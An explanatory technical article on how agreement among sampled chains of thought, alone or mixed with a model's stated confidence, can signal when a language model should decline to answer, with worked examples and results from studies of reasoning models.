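# Agreement among sampled reasoning chains as a signal for when a model should decline to answer

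## Reasoning models, sampled chains and declining to answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most systems pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If a question has a single correct answer and ten runs give ten different answers, at least nine of them are wrong, and "I don't know" would often have been a better reply. Researchers call declining to answer, in this or any other way, abstention.

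*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, presented SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of the questions is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer is Michio Sugeno. Suppose that one model, asked ten times in separate conversations, names Sugeno seven times and three other people once each, while a second model names five people twice each. A user who asks only once gets a single name from either model, quite possibly in the same assured tone, and would have to repeat the question to see that the first model's answers agree more often.

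In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. They also asked the model in ten separate trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 every time, although the word has one. Since ten trials produced only two answers, one of those wrong answers must have come up at least five times. Asking again quickly shows that the birthday was a guess, but it is much less useful for detecting the miscount.

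### Chains of thought, and why they differ

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that a model writes before its final answer. A chain is one complete run on a question, including both the reasoning and the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that prompting alone could get sufficiently large models to write such steps, by placing a few worked examples before the question. One problem concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples showed only questions and answers. When the examples also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. When the model wrote its reasoning after the answer instead, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, which suggests that the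 final answer depends on the steps written before it.

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle it produces the same chain every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so chains can differ. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, these become roughly 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and the less likely token is drawn less often. Developers of current reasoning models recommend fairly high temperatures. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) followed those recommendations in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 1.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.6.

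One early sampled token can change a whole solution, because every later token depends on the text before it. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a problem given to PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? The greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another put the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

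### Training on answers that a program can check

In 2022, the usual way to get a chain of thought from a language model was to prompt for it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. The central training technique is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier pipelines scored a model's responses with a second neural network trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces that network with a checking program. In the simplest version, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the program extracts the final answer, compares it with a reference, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

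DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the procedure in detail. For each training question the model samples 16 chains at temperature 1, and a rule-based checker scores them. The 16 chains form a rollout group, and the algorithm judges each chain against the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the chain's own reward and A is its advantage, which sets how strongly and in which direction the update adjusts the model. Suppose 4 of the 16 chains are right. If we ignore a second reward that DeepSeek gave for keeping to the required format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct chain gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct chains more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every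 reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the version trained by this method alone. During training, its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length.

Under a binary reward of this kind, a chain that ends in "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong guess, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues make the same observation about benchmarks that give one point for a correct answer and none for a blank. RLVR therefore gives a model no reason to abstain unless the developer rewards abstention separately.

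### Majority voting and its second use

Wang and colleagues devised their method, self-consistency, to get more questions right. It has three steps: prompt the model to reason step by step, sample several chains where one would normally take the single greedy chain, and choose the final answer that the most chains share. If m chains end in answers a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the answer a that maximises the count

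Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a],

where the bracket contributes 1 if chain i ended in a and 0 otherwise. The reasoning plays no part in the count. For arithmetic problems a small parser reads the first number after the words "The answer is" and ignores the rest. The winner is the majority answer, a loose name, because it needs only more votes than any rival and may have fewer than half.

With 40 chains per question, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the chain, adjusted for length, but this did no better than plain counting, at 74.1%. To explain why voting helps, they hypothesized that correct chains tend to agree on an answer more than faulty ones do, even when their reasoning differs. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which LaMDA 137B, another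 Google model, had reached a wrong answer, and found that 46% were almost correct, with only a minor flaw such as a calculation error or one missing step. This makes the hypothesis plausible, because such mistakes would probably produce many different answers.

Majority voting can also entrench an error, because it amplifies whatever answer the model already tends to give. It helps only when that answer is right. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two possible answers, where the model is correct 60% of the time. A majority vote over 40 independent chains is then right about 90% of the time. If the model is correct only 40% of the time, the same vote returns the wrong answer about 90% of the time.

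The method also needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, names, dates or multiple-choice letters. Wang and colleagues note that using it on free text would first require some measure of whether two responses agree or contradict each other.

Sampled chains can also be used to decide whether to answer at all. A majority answer doesn't show how strongly the chains agreed. Ten chains that split 10–0 and ten that split 4–3–3 both yield one, and the user sees no difference. The same paper proposed keeping the count and treating low consistency as a sign of low confidence, so that the method gives a model some ability to "know when it doesn't know". The system computes the vote share, which is the fraction of chains that end in the majority answer, and abstains if it falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the first of the two models asked about the Rosenblatt Award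 would answer "Michio Sugeno" on a vote share of 0.7, and the second would decline on a vote share of 0.2.

The idea of letting a classifier decline is much older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who derived the best rule for balancing errors against the penalty for declining to classify a case.

### Correct, wrong and declined

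A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a system that may decline to answer. SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. For example, if a model is asked which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup and replies "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure", the response is graded incorrect because part of it contradicts the reference answer. A response counts as not attempted only if it neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it.

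Coverage is the fraction of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) uses "hallucination ratio" to mean the fraction of all questions, including declined ones, that the system answers wrongly.

If a system answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 40, its coverage is 60/100, or 60%. Its selective accuracy is 40/60, or 67%, and its hallucination ratio is 20/100, or 20%. The hallucination ratio equals coverage multiplied by the error rate among answered questions (1 − selective accuracy): 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.

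We can't tell from these figures whether the 40 abstentions were good decisions. *I-CALM* (2026) checks this by making the model give its best guess after each abstention. Suppose 10 of the 40 forced guesses are right and 30 are wrong. Without the option to decline, the system would have scored 50 right and 50 wrong. Abstention therefore prevented 30 of the 50 errors and lost 10 of the 50 correct answers. Declining 40 questions at random would have removed 20 of each on average.

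| Policy on the same 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Hallucination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Decline 40 at random | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Decline 40 using a signal | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 67% | 20% |

The lottery cuts the hallucination ratio, the share of all questions answered wrongly, from 50% to 30% by declining questions at random. For this reason, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing systems on one score in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has a lower hallucination ratio, 0.05% against 8%, but the second answers 72% of all questions correctly, against 4.95%. Neither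 measure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about. A fair comparison measures the models' errors when both answer the same share of questions.

A written instruction is a poor way to hold coverage at a chosen level. Zhao and colleagues told their models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Two of them, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, then declined more than 80% of the time, and the researchers had to drop the instruction for both. A numerical score with an adjustable threshold gives finer control, because coverage falls as the threshold rises.

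### Ranking and calibration

A score such as the vote share can rank answers well without being calibrated, or be calibrated without ranking them well. It ranks answers well if correct ones tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect; some papers multiply the figure by 100. A score is calibrated if its values match how often answers are right, so that three quarters of the answers with a score of 0.75 are correct.

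Suppose a score assigns 0.99 and 0.98 to two correct answers and 0.97 and 0.96 to two wrong ones. Both correct answers rank above both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. But the scores are useless as probabilities, since they imply an accuracy near 98% when the actual accuracy is 50%. If the score were 0.5 for all four answers, it would be perfectly calibrated but would not separate the correct answers from the wrong ones.

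Abstention first requires scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. In the first example, a threshold of 0.975 would separate the two, but someone has to find it by testing on questions with known answers. With calibrated scores, someone who will accept at most a one-in-ten chance of error on any answer can set the threshold at 0.9 without that testing.

Both measures usually compare answers to different questions, but voting among answers to one question requires a score that distinguishes between those answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Every answer to an easy question gets a score of 0.95, and every answer to a hard one gets 0.05. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and if easy and hard questions are equally common, their AUROC is 0.95. They would work very well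 for deciding which questions to decline, but they can't help choose between two answers to the same question, because both answers get the same score.

Del and colleagues evaluate their signals by AUROC and do not assess calibration. One of these signals is stated confidence, the model's written estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. These estimates are often poorly calibrated even when their order is informative. The vote share is also hard to read as a probability, because it moves in steps set by the number of chains. With two chains it can only be 0.5 or 1, and a share of 1 does not mean the answer is certain.

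## What agreement among final answers measures

A vote share is an estimate of something nobody can observe directly. Suppose a model would name Michio Sugeno in 70% of all the chains it might write about the Rosenblatt Award. Ten chains could then contain seven Sugenos, but also five or nine. The underlying 70% is the agreement rate, the probability that a fresh chain gives the same final answer as a given chain. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, write it as

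s(x, a) = P(A′ ≡ a | x)

where x is the question, a is the final answer of one chain, and A′ is the final answer of another chain sampled independently. The sign ≡ means that a matching rule treats the two answers as the same. For mathematics Zollo and colleagues require an exact match. For verbal answers they use a small language model that checks whether each answer implies the other.

The agreement rate depends on the matching rule and the sampling settings as well as on the model. A rule that fails to match "1/2" with "0.5" lowers the rate. A temperature close to zero pushes it towards 1 on every question, because almost every chain then repeats the greedy chain, whether or not that chain is correct. Within the ordinary range, temperature may matter little. Zollo and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the comparison chains and found no significant difference in their results.

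If a model gives a certain answer with probability p, the share of n chains that give that answer has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.7 and ten chains, this is √0.021, or about 0.14. The answer then appears in five or fewer of the ten chains about 15% of the time, and in nine or ten chains another 15% of the time. Using forty chains halves the standard error to 0.07.

The vote share also tends to be too high because the system picks the most common answer after seeing the votes. If a model gives each of five answers with a probability of 0.2, ten chains split evenly only about 1% of the time. Otherwise, the most common answer has a vote share of at least 0.3. Zollo and colleagues avoid this bias by fixing one chain's answer first and counting matches only among the other chains.

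### Vote share, margin and entropy

The vote share ignores how the remaining votes fall. Two other measures take them into account. The margin is the vote share minus the share of the runner-up. Answer entropy is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of chains that end in answer j. It is 0 when all chains agree and grows as the votes spread over more answers. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

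| Ten chains split | Vote share | Margin | Entropy (nats) | 1 − H / ln(number of distinct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–3–1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.24 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2–2–2–2–2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.61 | 0 |

The 6–3–1 and 6–1–1–1–1 splits have the same vote share, but margin and entropy rank them differently. The 6–1–1–1–1 split is more reassuring by margin, since no rival has more than one vote, while 6–3–1 is more reassuring by entropy, since the votes cover three answers instead of five. Neither order is right in general. A rival with three votes could overtake the leader after a few more chains. Four rivals with one vote each are unlikely to, but they do show that the model goes wrong on this question in several different ways.

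Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared these measures as confidence scores. Their entropy score, shown in the last column of the table, divides H by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers. This division reverses the order of the 6–3–1 and 6–1–1–1–1 splits and gives 5–5 and 2–2–2–2–2 the same score. Their findings about "entropy" therefore may not apply to plain answer entropy.

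The comparison predates reasoning models. It covered eleven language models, from LLaMA-7B to GPT-4, on nine datasets, with 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence value and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For GPT-4, the margin scored 0.114, entropy 0.116 and the vote share 0.119, while the better of two forms of stated confidence scored 0.154. For LLaMA-70B, the vote share was best at 0.154, ahead of the margin (0.165) and entropy (0.182). The vote share was also best for most of the other open models.

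Lyu and colleagues suspected that training on human preference ratings explained the difference between the two groups, but they could test this on only one pair of models. In Olmo-7B, the vote share scored best of the three measures before that training and worst after it. The Brier score also treats each number as a probability. Because the margin can never exceed the vote share, it may score better or worse simply because it is lower, regardless of how well it would separate questions to answer from questions to decline. A more robust result is that three to five samples gave much better confidence estimates than one, with little further gain after 15 to 20.

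### From agreement to correctness

The case for trusting a common answer is that a model's chains are independent draws, and that correct chains all end in the same answer while wrong ones scatter because there are many ways to go wrong. On this argument, an answer that many chains share is probably correct.

Sampled chains are independent given the question, because the system starts each one from the same question with fresh random draws and no chain has access to another. Across many questions, though, the errors of two chains are correlated, because the model is more likely to err on some questions than on others. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. The correlation ρ between the errors of two chains is then 0.64. By the usual formula for the effective number of correlated observations, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), ten chains are equivalent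 to about 1.5 chains with uncorrelated errors.

Using different models reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten language models judging other models' output. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Convergence holds almost by definition when a question has one correct answer and the matching rule recognises different forms of that answer. It fails for a request such as "name a prime number between 10 and 20", where a model that is always right could split its votes among 11, 13, 17 and 19. Even when convergence holds, we cannot infer from it how many of the chains are correct.

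The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that wrong chains reach different answers, which Wang and colleagues offered only as a hypothesis. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, still calls it an intuition.

How often agreeing chains are correct depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose 40% of a model's chains on some question are correct, and the other 60% are spread evenly over 60 wrong answers. Two chains are both correct with probability 0.16 and share a wrong answer with probability 60 × 0.01² = 0.006, so if they agree, they are right 96% of the time. If all the wrong chains instead give the same answer, two chains share it with probability 0.36, and a pair that agrees is right only 31% of the time, although 40% of the chains are still correct.

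### When wrong chains agree

One reason wrong chains may give the same answer is a shared misconception. If a small model has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably name Sydney in nearly every chain, and writing out more steps gives it no new information.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat an error in this way, using trivia and science questions and nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, none of them a reasoning model. For each question a model got wrong under greedy decoding, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the remaining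 mistakes. An entropy-based score separated self-consistent errors from correct answers about as badly as chance or worse. This is expected because the definition selects wrong answers that do not vary.

Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause but did not test this. In their results, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, which suggests that many of these errors are specific to one model. If most of them came from false beliefs that are common on the web, the overlap would probably be higher. But the Llama model is also much larger, so the overlap may be low because it gets more of these questions right.

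*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 candidate solutions written by one model, Qwen3-235B. Choosing by agreement across different models was more accurate than a vote among the candidates themselves on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points.

However, nearly all models share some errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Across the questions, that share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%. A mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so some of these "errors" may be correct answers.

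An arithmetic question can lead wrong chains to the same answer without any false belief about the world. If a car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h, its average speed is 40 km/h, because it spends twice as long on the slower leg. Every chain that takes the tempting shortcut of averaging the two speeds gets 45. Henry's bike trip has a similar trap, since any chain that leaves out the second stop's distance from the end will answer 40 miles. Calculation slips are more likely to produce different wrong answers, so whether wrong chains agree depends on the kind of mistake a question tends to cause.

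On a question with two options, all wrong chains give the same answer, so the leading answer's vote share cannot fall below 0.5. A model that picks at random will reach a share of 0.7 or more over ten chains about 34% of the time. If it picked at random among 100 possible answers, it would practically never reach that share. The same vote share is therefore much weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question than on one with a numerical answer.

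The results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. With a single greedy chain, PaLM-540B scored 79.0% on both SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Voting over 40 chains raised accuracy to 86.6% on SVAMP but only to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. The small number of options may not be the only reason for the smaller gain on CommonsenseQA, since chains probably also share misconceptions more often on commonsense questions.

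### What more samples can establish

Drawing more chains does settle one matter, namely which answer the model is most likely to give. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, bound the probability that the majority answer differs from the model's most probable answer. If there are k possible answers, and the most probable one leads the next by δ, then after n chains

P(majority answer ≠ most probable answer) ≤ (k − 1) e^(−nδ²/2)

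The bound assumes independent chains and a single most probable answer. Solving for n shows that (2/δ²) ln((k − 1)/ε) chains are enough to keep the probability of a mismatch below ε. If a model's true answer probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the lead δ is 0.3, and 82 chains are enough for ε = 0.05. If the probabilities are 0.6 for one answer and 0.1 for each of four others, δ is 0.5 and 36 chains are enough. With three possible answers and δ = 0.1, the number rises to 738.

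The bound is loose for small samples. With answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and ten chains, it exceeds 1 and is useless, while the exact chance that the most probable answer fails to win outright is about 20%. δ is also unknown in advance, so Cordero-Encinar and Duncan give a second rule that checks the votes after each chain and stops once the lead is convincing. According to the project page for *Certified Self-Consistency*, this takes roughly 2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε) chains, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest answer probabilities. With p₁ = 0.6, that is about 60 chains if p₂ is 0.3 and 17 if p₂ is 0.1.

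An answer may also be missing from the sample. One with a probability of 0.1 fails to appear in ten chains about 35% of the time. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that works even when the possible answers are unknown. It certifies an answer only when that answer is clearly ahead of its closest observed rival and clearly more probable than any answer not yet sampled. The user has to name the answer before sampling starts.

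All these guarantees concern the model's own distribution of answers and don't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose the probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 belong to the car problem, with 0.6 for the wrong answer, 45 km/h, and 0.3 for 40. With 82 chains, the vote will settle on 45 at least 95% of the time, and with 800 it will do so almost every time. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write that enough samples make the majority vote "correct" with high probability, but they mean that it equals the most probable answer. Ota and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee is distinct from correctness. More chains do make the decision to answer or decline more repeatable.

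Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also found that the top answer's lead tended to be less clear on harder problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. This is encouraging for the use of agreement as a signal, but they observed it only on particular models and problems.

### Reading a vote share as a probability

A vote share can be read as a probability of being right only if it is calibrated, meaning that majority answers with a share of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that covers every answer that received votes. Across questions whose votes split 6–3–1, the runner-up must also be right 30% of the time and the third answer 10%. A system that only chooses between giving the majority answer and declining needs only the majority answer's share to be calibrated.

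The voting procedure does not ensure that vote shares are calibrated. If a thousand voters each get any two-option question right with probability 0.7, independently of one another, the correct answer receives about 70% of the votes and almost always wins, so a share of 0.7 corresponds to an accuracy close to 100%. Singer and colleagues prove more generally that, if voters are independent once the true answer is fixed, plain vote shares approach calibration as the number of voters grows only if the voters are, on average, almost always right. Across 39 datasets labelled by people, they found that vote shares were too low on average.

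Chains from one model do not meet the condition of that theorem, because a trap pulls many of them towards the same wrong answer. The vote share then overstates the chance that the answer is correct. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pause and Reflect* that the vote share is misleading whenever the most common answer is wrong. Overall, it can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the mix of questions, and a vote share calibrated on one test set may be inaccurate on another.

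Zollo and colleagues separate the sources of error with an inequality. Let C be a confidence value, S the agreement rate, and Z a variable that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

where E[· | C] is the average over answers with confidence C. The left side is the calibration error. On the right, |E[S | C] − C| measures how far the confidence value is from the agreement rate, and more sampling can shrink it. The term |E[Z − S | C]| measures how far agreement is from correctness, and only questions with known answers can reveal its size.

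Gu and colleagues prove that refusing to answer when the majority answer's share is below a threshold raises selective accuracy if and only if correct majority answers reach that threshold more often than wrong ones do. This holds whether or not the shares are calibrated.

### Counting "I don't know" votes

Some chains may end in "I don't know", and the vote share depends on how the system counts them. Suppose five of ten chains give one answer, two give another and three abstain. The leading answer's vote share is 5/7, or 0.71, if the system drops the abstentions, and 0.5 if it keeps them in the denominator.

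Dropping abstentions from the vote count is risky. If nine chains abstain and one gives a name, the name gets a vote share of 1 from a single vote, whereas keeping the abstentions in the denominator gives 0.1. The system can also count "I don't know" as an ordinary answer and decline when it gets the most votes. With four abstentions and two names at three votes each, it would decline without needing a threshold. But nine abstentions out of ten would also produce a vote share of 0.9 and a low entropy, which could be mistaken for confidence in an answer, so the system has to check which answer won before it uses the score.

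## How well agreement predicts correctness

Del and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of how well agreement predicts correctness in reasoning models, running three open models on 17 tasks. Two, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, were trained with RLVR. The third, DeepSeek-R1-8B, is a small Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1.

The three mathematical tasks are GSM8K, the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. Eight more tasks count as STEM, which here includes health and economics as well as GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The remaining six, including law, business and psychology, count as humanities.

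For each question, the researchers sampled ten chains, each ending with an answer and a confidence number from 1 to 100. To estimate the AUROC for two chains, they repeatedly drew two of the ten at random for every question, found the majority answer (breaking ties at random), and measured how well each signal separated right majority answers from wrong ones. They did the same for five and eight chains. Stated confidence is the average over the chains that gave the majority answer, and the mix is the average of that number and the vote share. The AUROCs below are multiplied by 100 and averaged over models and tasks.

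| Domain | Signal | 1 chain | 2 chains | 5 chains | 8 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Vote share | – | 70.6 | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| | Stated confidence | 71.3 | 73.4 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| | Equal mix | – | 84.2 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| STEM | Vote share | – | 66.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| | Stated confidence | 73.8 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| | Equal mix | – | 80.2 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Humanities | Vote share | – | 63.3 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
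| | Stated confidence | 68.5 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| | Equal mix | – | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.0 |

Vote share predicts correctness, but on average less well than stated confidence from the same number of chains. In STEM, vote share from five chains (73.2) did slightly worse than the confidence a model stated at the end of a single chain (73.8). Lyu and colleagues found that vote share did better for GPT-4, although their Brier scores also depend on calibration.

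The extra chains improved the ranking more than they did the answers. Voting over eight chains instead of using one raised average accuracy by only about two percentage points in each domain, for example from 79.1% to 81.0% in STEM.

### Ties, and why the mix works

Since two chains allow only two vote shares, most comparisons between a right and a wrong answer end in a tie. If both chains agree on a fraction c of the right answers and a fraction w of the wrong ones, then

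AUROC = 1/2 + (c − w)/2

The mathematics figure of 0.706 therefore means that two chains agreed about 41 percentage points more often on right answers than on wrong ones. In the humanities the gap was about 27 points. With more chains, the vote share can take more values, which breaks some ties. This is one reason it improves faster than stated confidence between two and eight chains in STEM and the humanities.

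Vote share cannot distinguish between questions on which every chain agrees, and sampling more chains does not help if they agree too. *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a weakness of voting, and one of Del and colleagues' results is probably an example. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, vote share had an AUROC of only 59.7 with eight chains, barely up from 57.0 with two. The model gets about 96% of these problems right. If all its right answers were unanimous, the eight-chain AUROC would mean that about 80% of its wrong answers were unanimous too. Some of those answers may be marked wrong only because of mistakes in the answer key.

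The mix gains so much at two chains because stated confidence breaks the ties. If two chains agree with an average confidence of 60%, the mix gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. If they disagree and the chosen one has a stated confidence of 95%, the mix gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725. A split pair can score higher than an agreeing pair only if its confidence is more than 50 percentage points higher. In practice, the mix mostly sorts questions by agreement first, and by stated confidence among questions with the same agreement.

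Del and colleagues also varied the weights and found that almost any mixture did about as well as an equal one. The two signals' rankings of questions differed most when there were few chains, and differed more in mathematics than in other domains. The gains from mixing fit this pattern. With two chains, the mix scored 12.9 points higher than stated confidence from one chain in mathematics, and 6.4 points higher in each of the other domains. Six more chains added another 4.2 points in mathematics and about 2 elsewhere.

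### The tasks behind the averages

The mix with two chains beats either signal alone with eight in all three domains and on 14 of the 17 individual tasks. The exceptions are AIME, GPQA Diamond and law, where the mix falls 0.5 to 1.4 points short of the better single signal.

The averages also don't show that the vote share beat stated confidence on four tasks at eight chains. This table lists those four tasks first, then four where the vote share did clearly worse.

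| Task | Vote share, 8 chains | Stated confidence, 8 chains | Equal mix, 2 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 90.0 | 81.7 | 89.5 |
| Law | 66.8 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| Physics | 79.4 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| Engineering | 83.5 | 83.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 77.6 | 84.9 | 85.5 |
| GSM8K | 70.7 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Computer science | 68.8 | 76.0 | 77.4 |
| Business | 76.3 | 83.2 | 84.3 |

Law is the most convincing case of the four. The vote share beat stated confidence for all three models, by 5 to 11 points, on 1,101 questions. This was mainly because stated confidence was so poor, not because agreement was especially good. The models got only about half of the law questions right, and their stated confidence did little to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The leads in physics and engineering are under one point, and neither holds for all three models.

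The AIME result is weaker than it looks. With eight chains, gpt-oss-20b got only about one of the 60 problems wrong (98.2% accuracy), so its AUROC depends on how that one answer ranks against the others. Qwen3-30B-A3B got about eight wrong, and its vote share had a much higher AUROC than its stated confidence (88.0 against 70.6). DeepSeek-R1-8B made the most errors, about 15, and its stated confidence did better than its vote share (95.2 against 89.7). The reported error ranges also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because the researchers redrew only the chains.

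AIME makes up a third of the mathematics average. Without it, the vote share at eight chains would no longer do better in mathematics than in STEM, averaging 74.2 against 75.5. The mix at eight chains would still do better in mathematics, averaging 85.6 against 82.0. The researchers suggest that uncertainty signals are better in mathematics because RLVR concentrates on it, but they did not isolate the effect of training.

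The size of stated confidence's lead also depends on how the prompt is worded. The main experiments used a prompt that told models to reflect on their certainty. In a separate comparison, a plain request for a confidence number scored 73.2 in mathematics, compared with 69.4 for the reflective prompt, but the reflective prompt did slightly better in the humanities. The plain request also improved results considerably on AIME, so part of the vote share's lead there may come from the choice of prompt.

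### Short and long reasoning at equal cost

A fixed number of tokens allows fewer long chains than short ones. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort in mathematics, physics and psychology, and plotted AUROC against the tokens used. At the same token budget, the vote share separated right from wrong answers markedly less well under long reasoning. Stated confidence still separated them well and kept improving with more samples.

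The paper's introduction gives a possible reason. During a long chain, a model may consider several candidate answers and discard most of them. A single chain would then deal with some of the doubt that would show up as disagreement between chains in a model that reasons briefly. For example, if one short chain produces 40 and another 25, a model that reasons at length might reach both numbers within one chain, compare them and settle on 25, and it might do the same in every other chain.

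The study does not test this explanation. A test could count the candidate answers that each long chain abandons and check whether they match the answers that short chains give to the same question. The study did find that adding the vote share to stated confidence helps a great deal. This counts against the extreme version of the explanation, in which a long chain leaves nothing for other chains to reveal, because the vote share would then add little.

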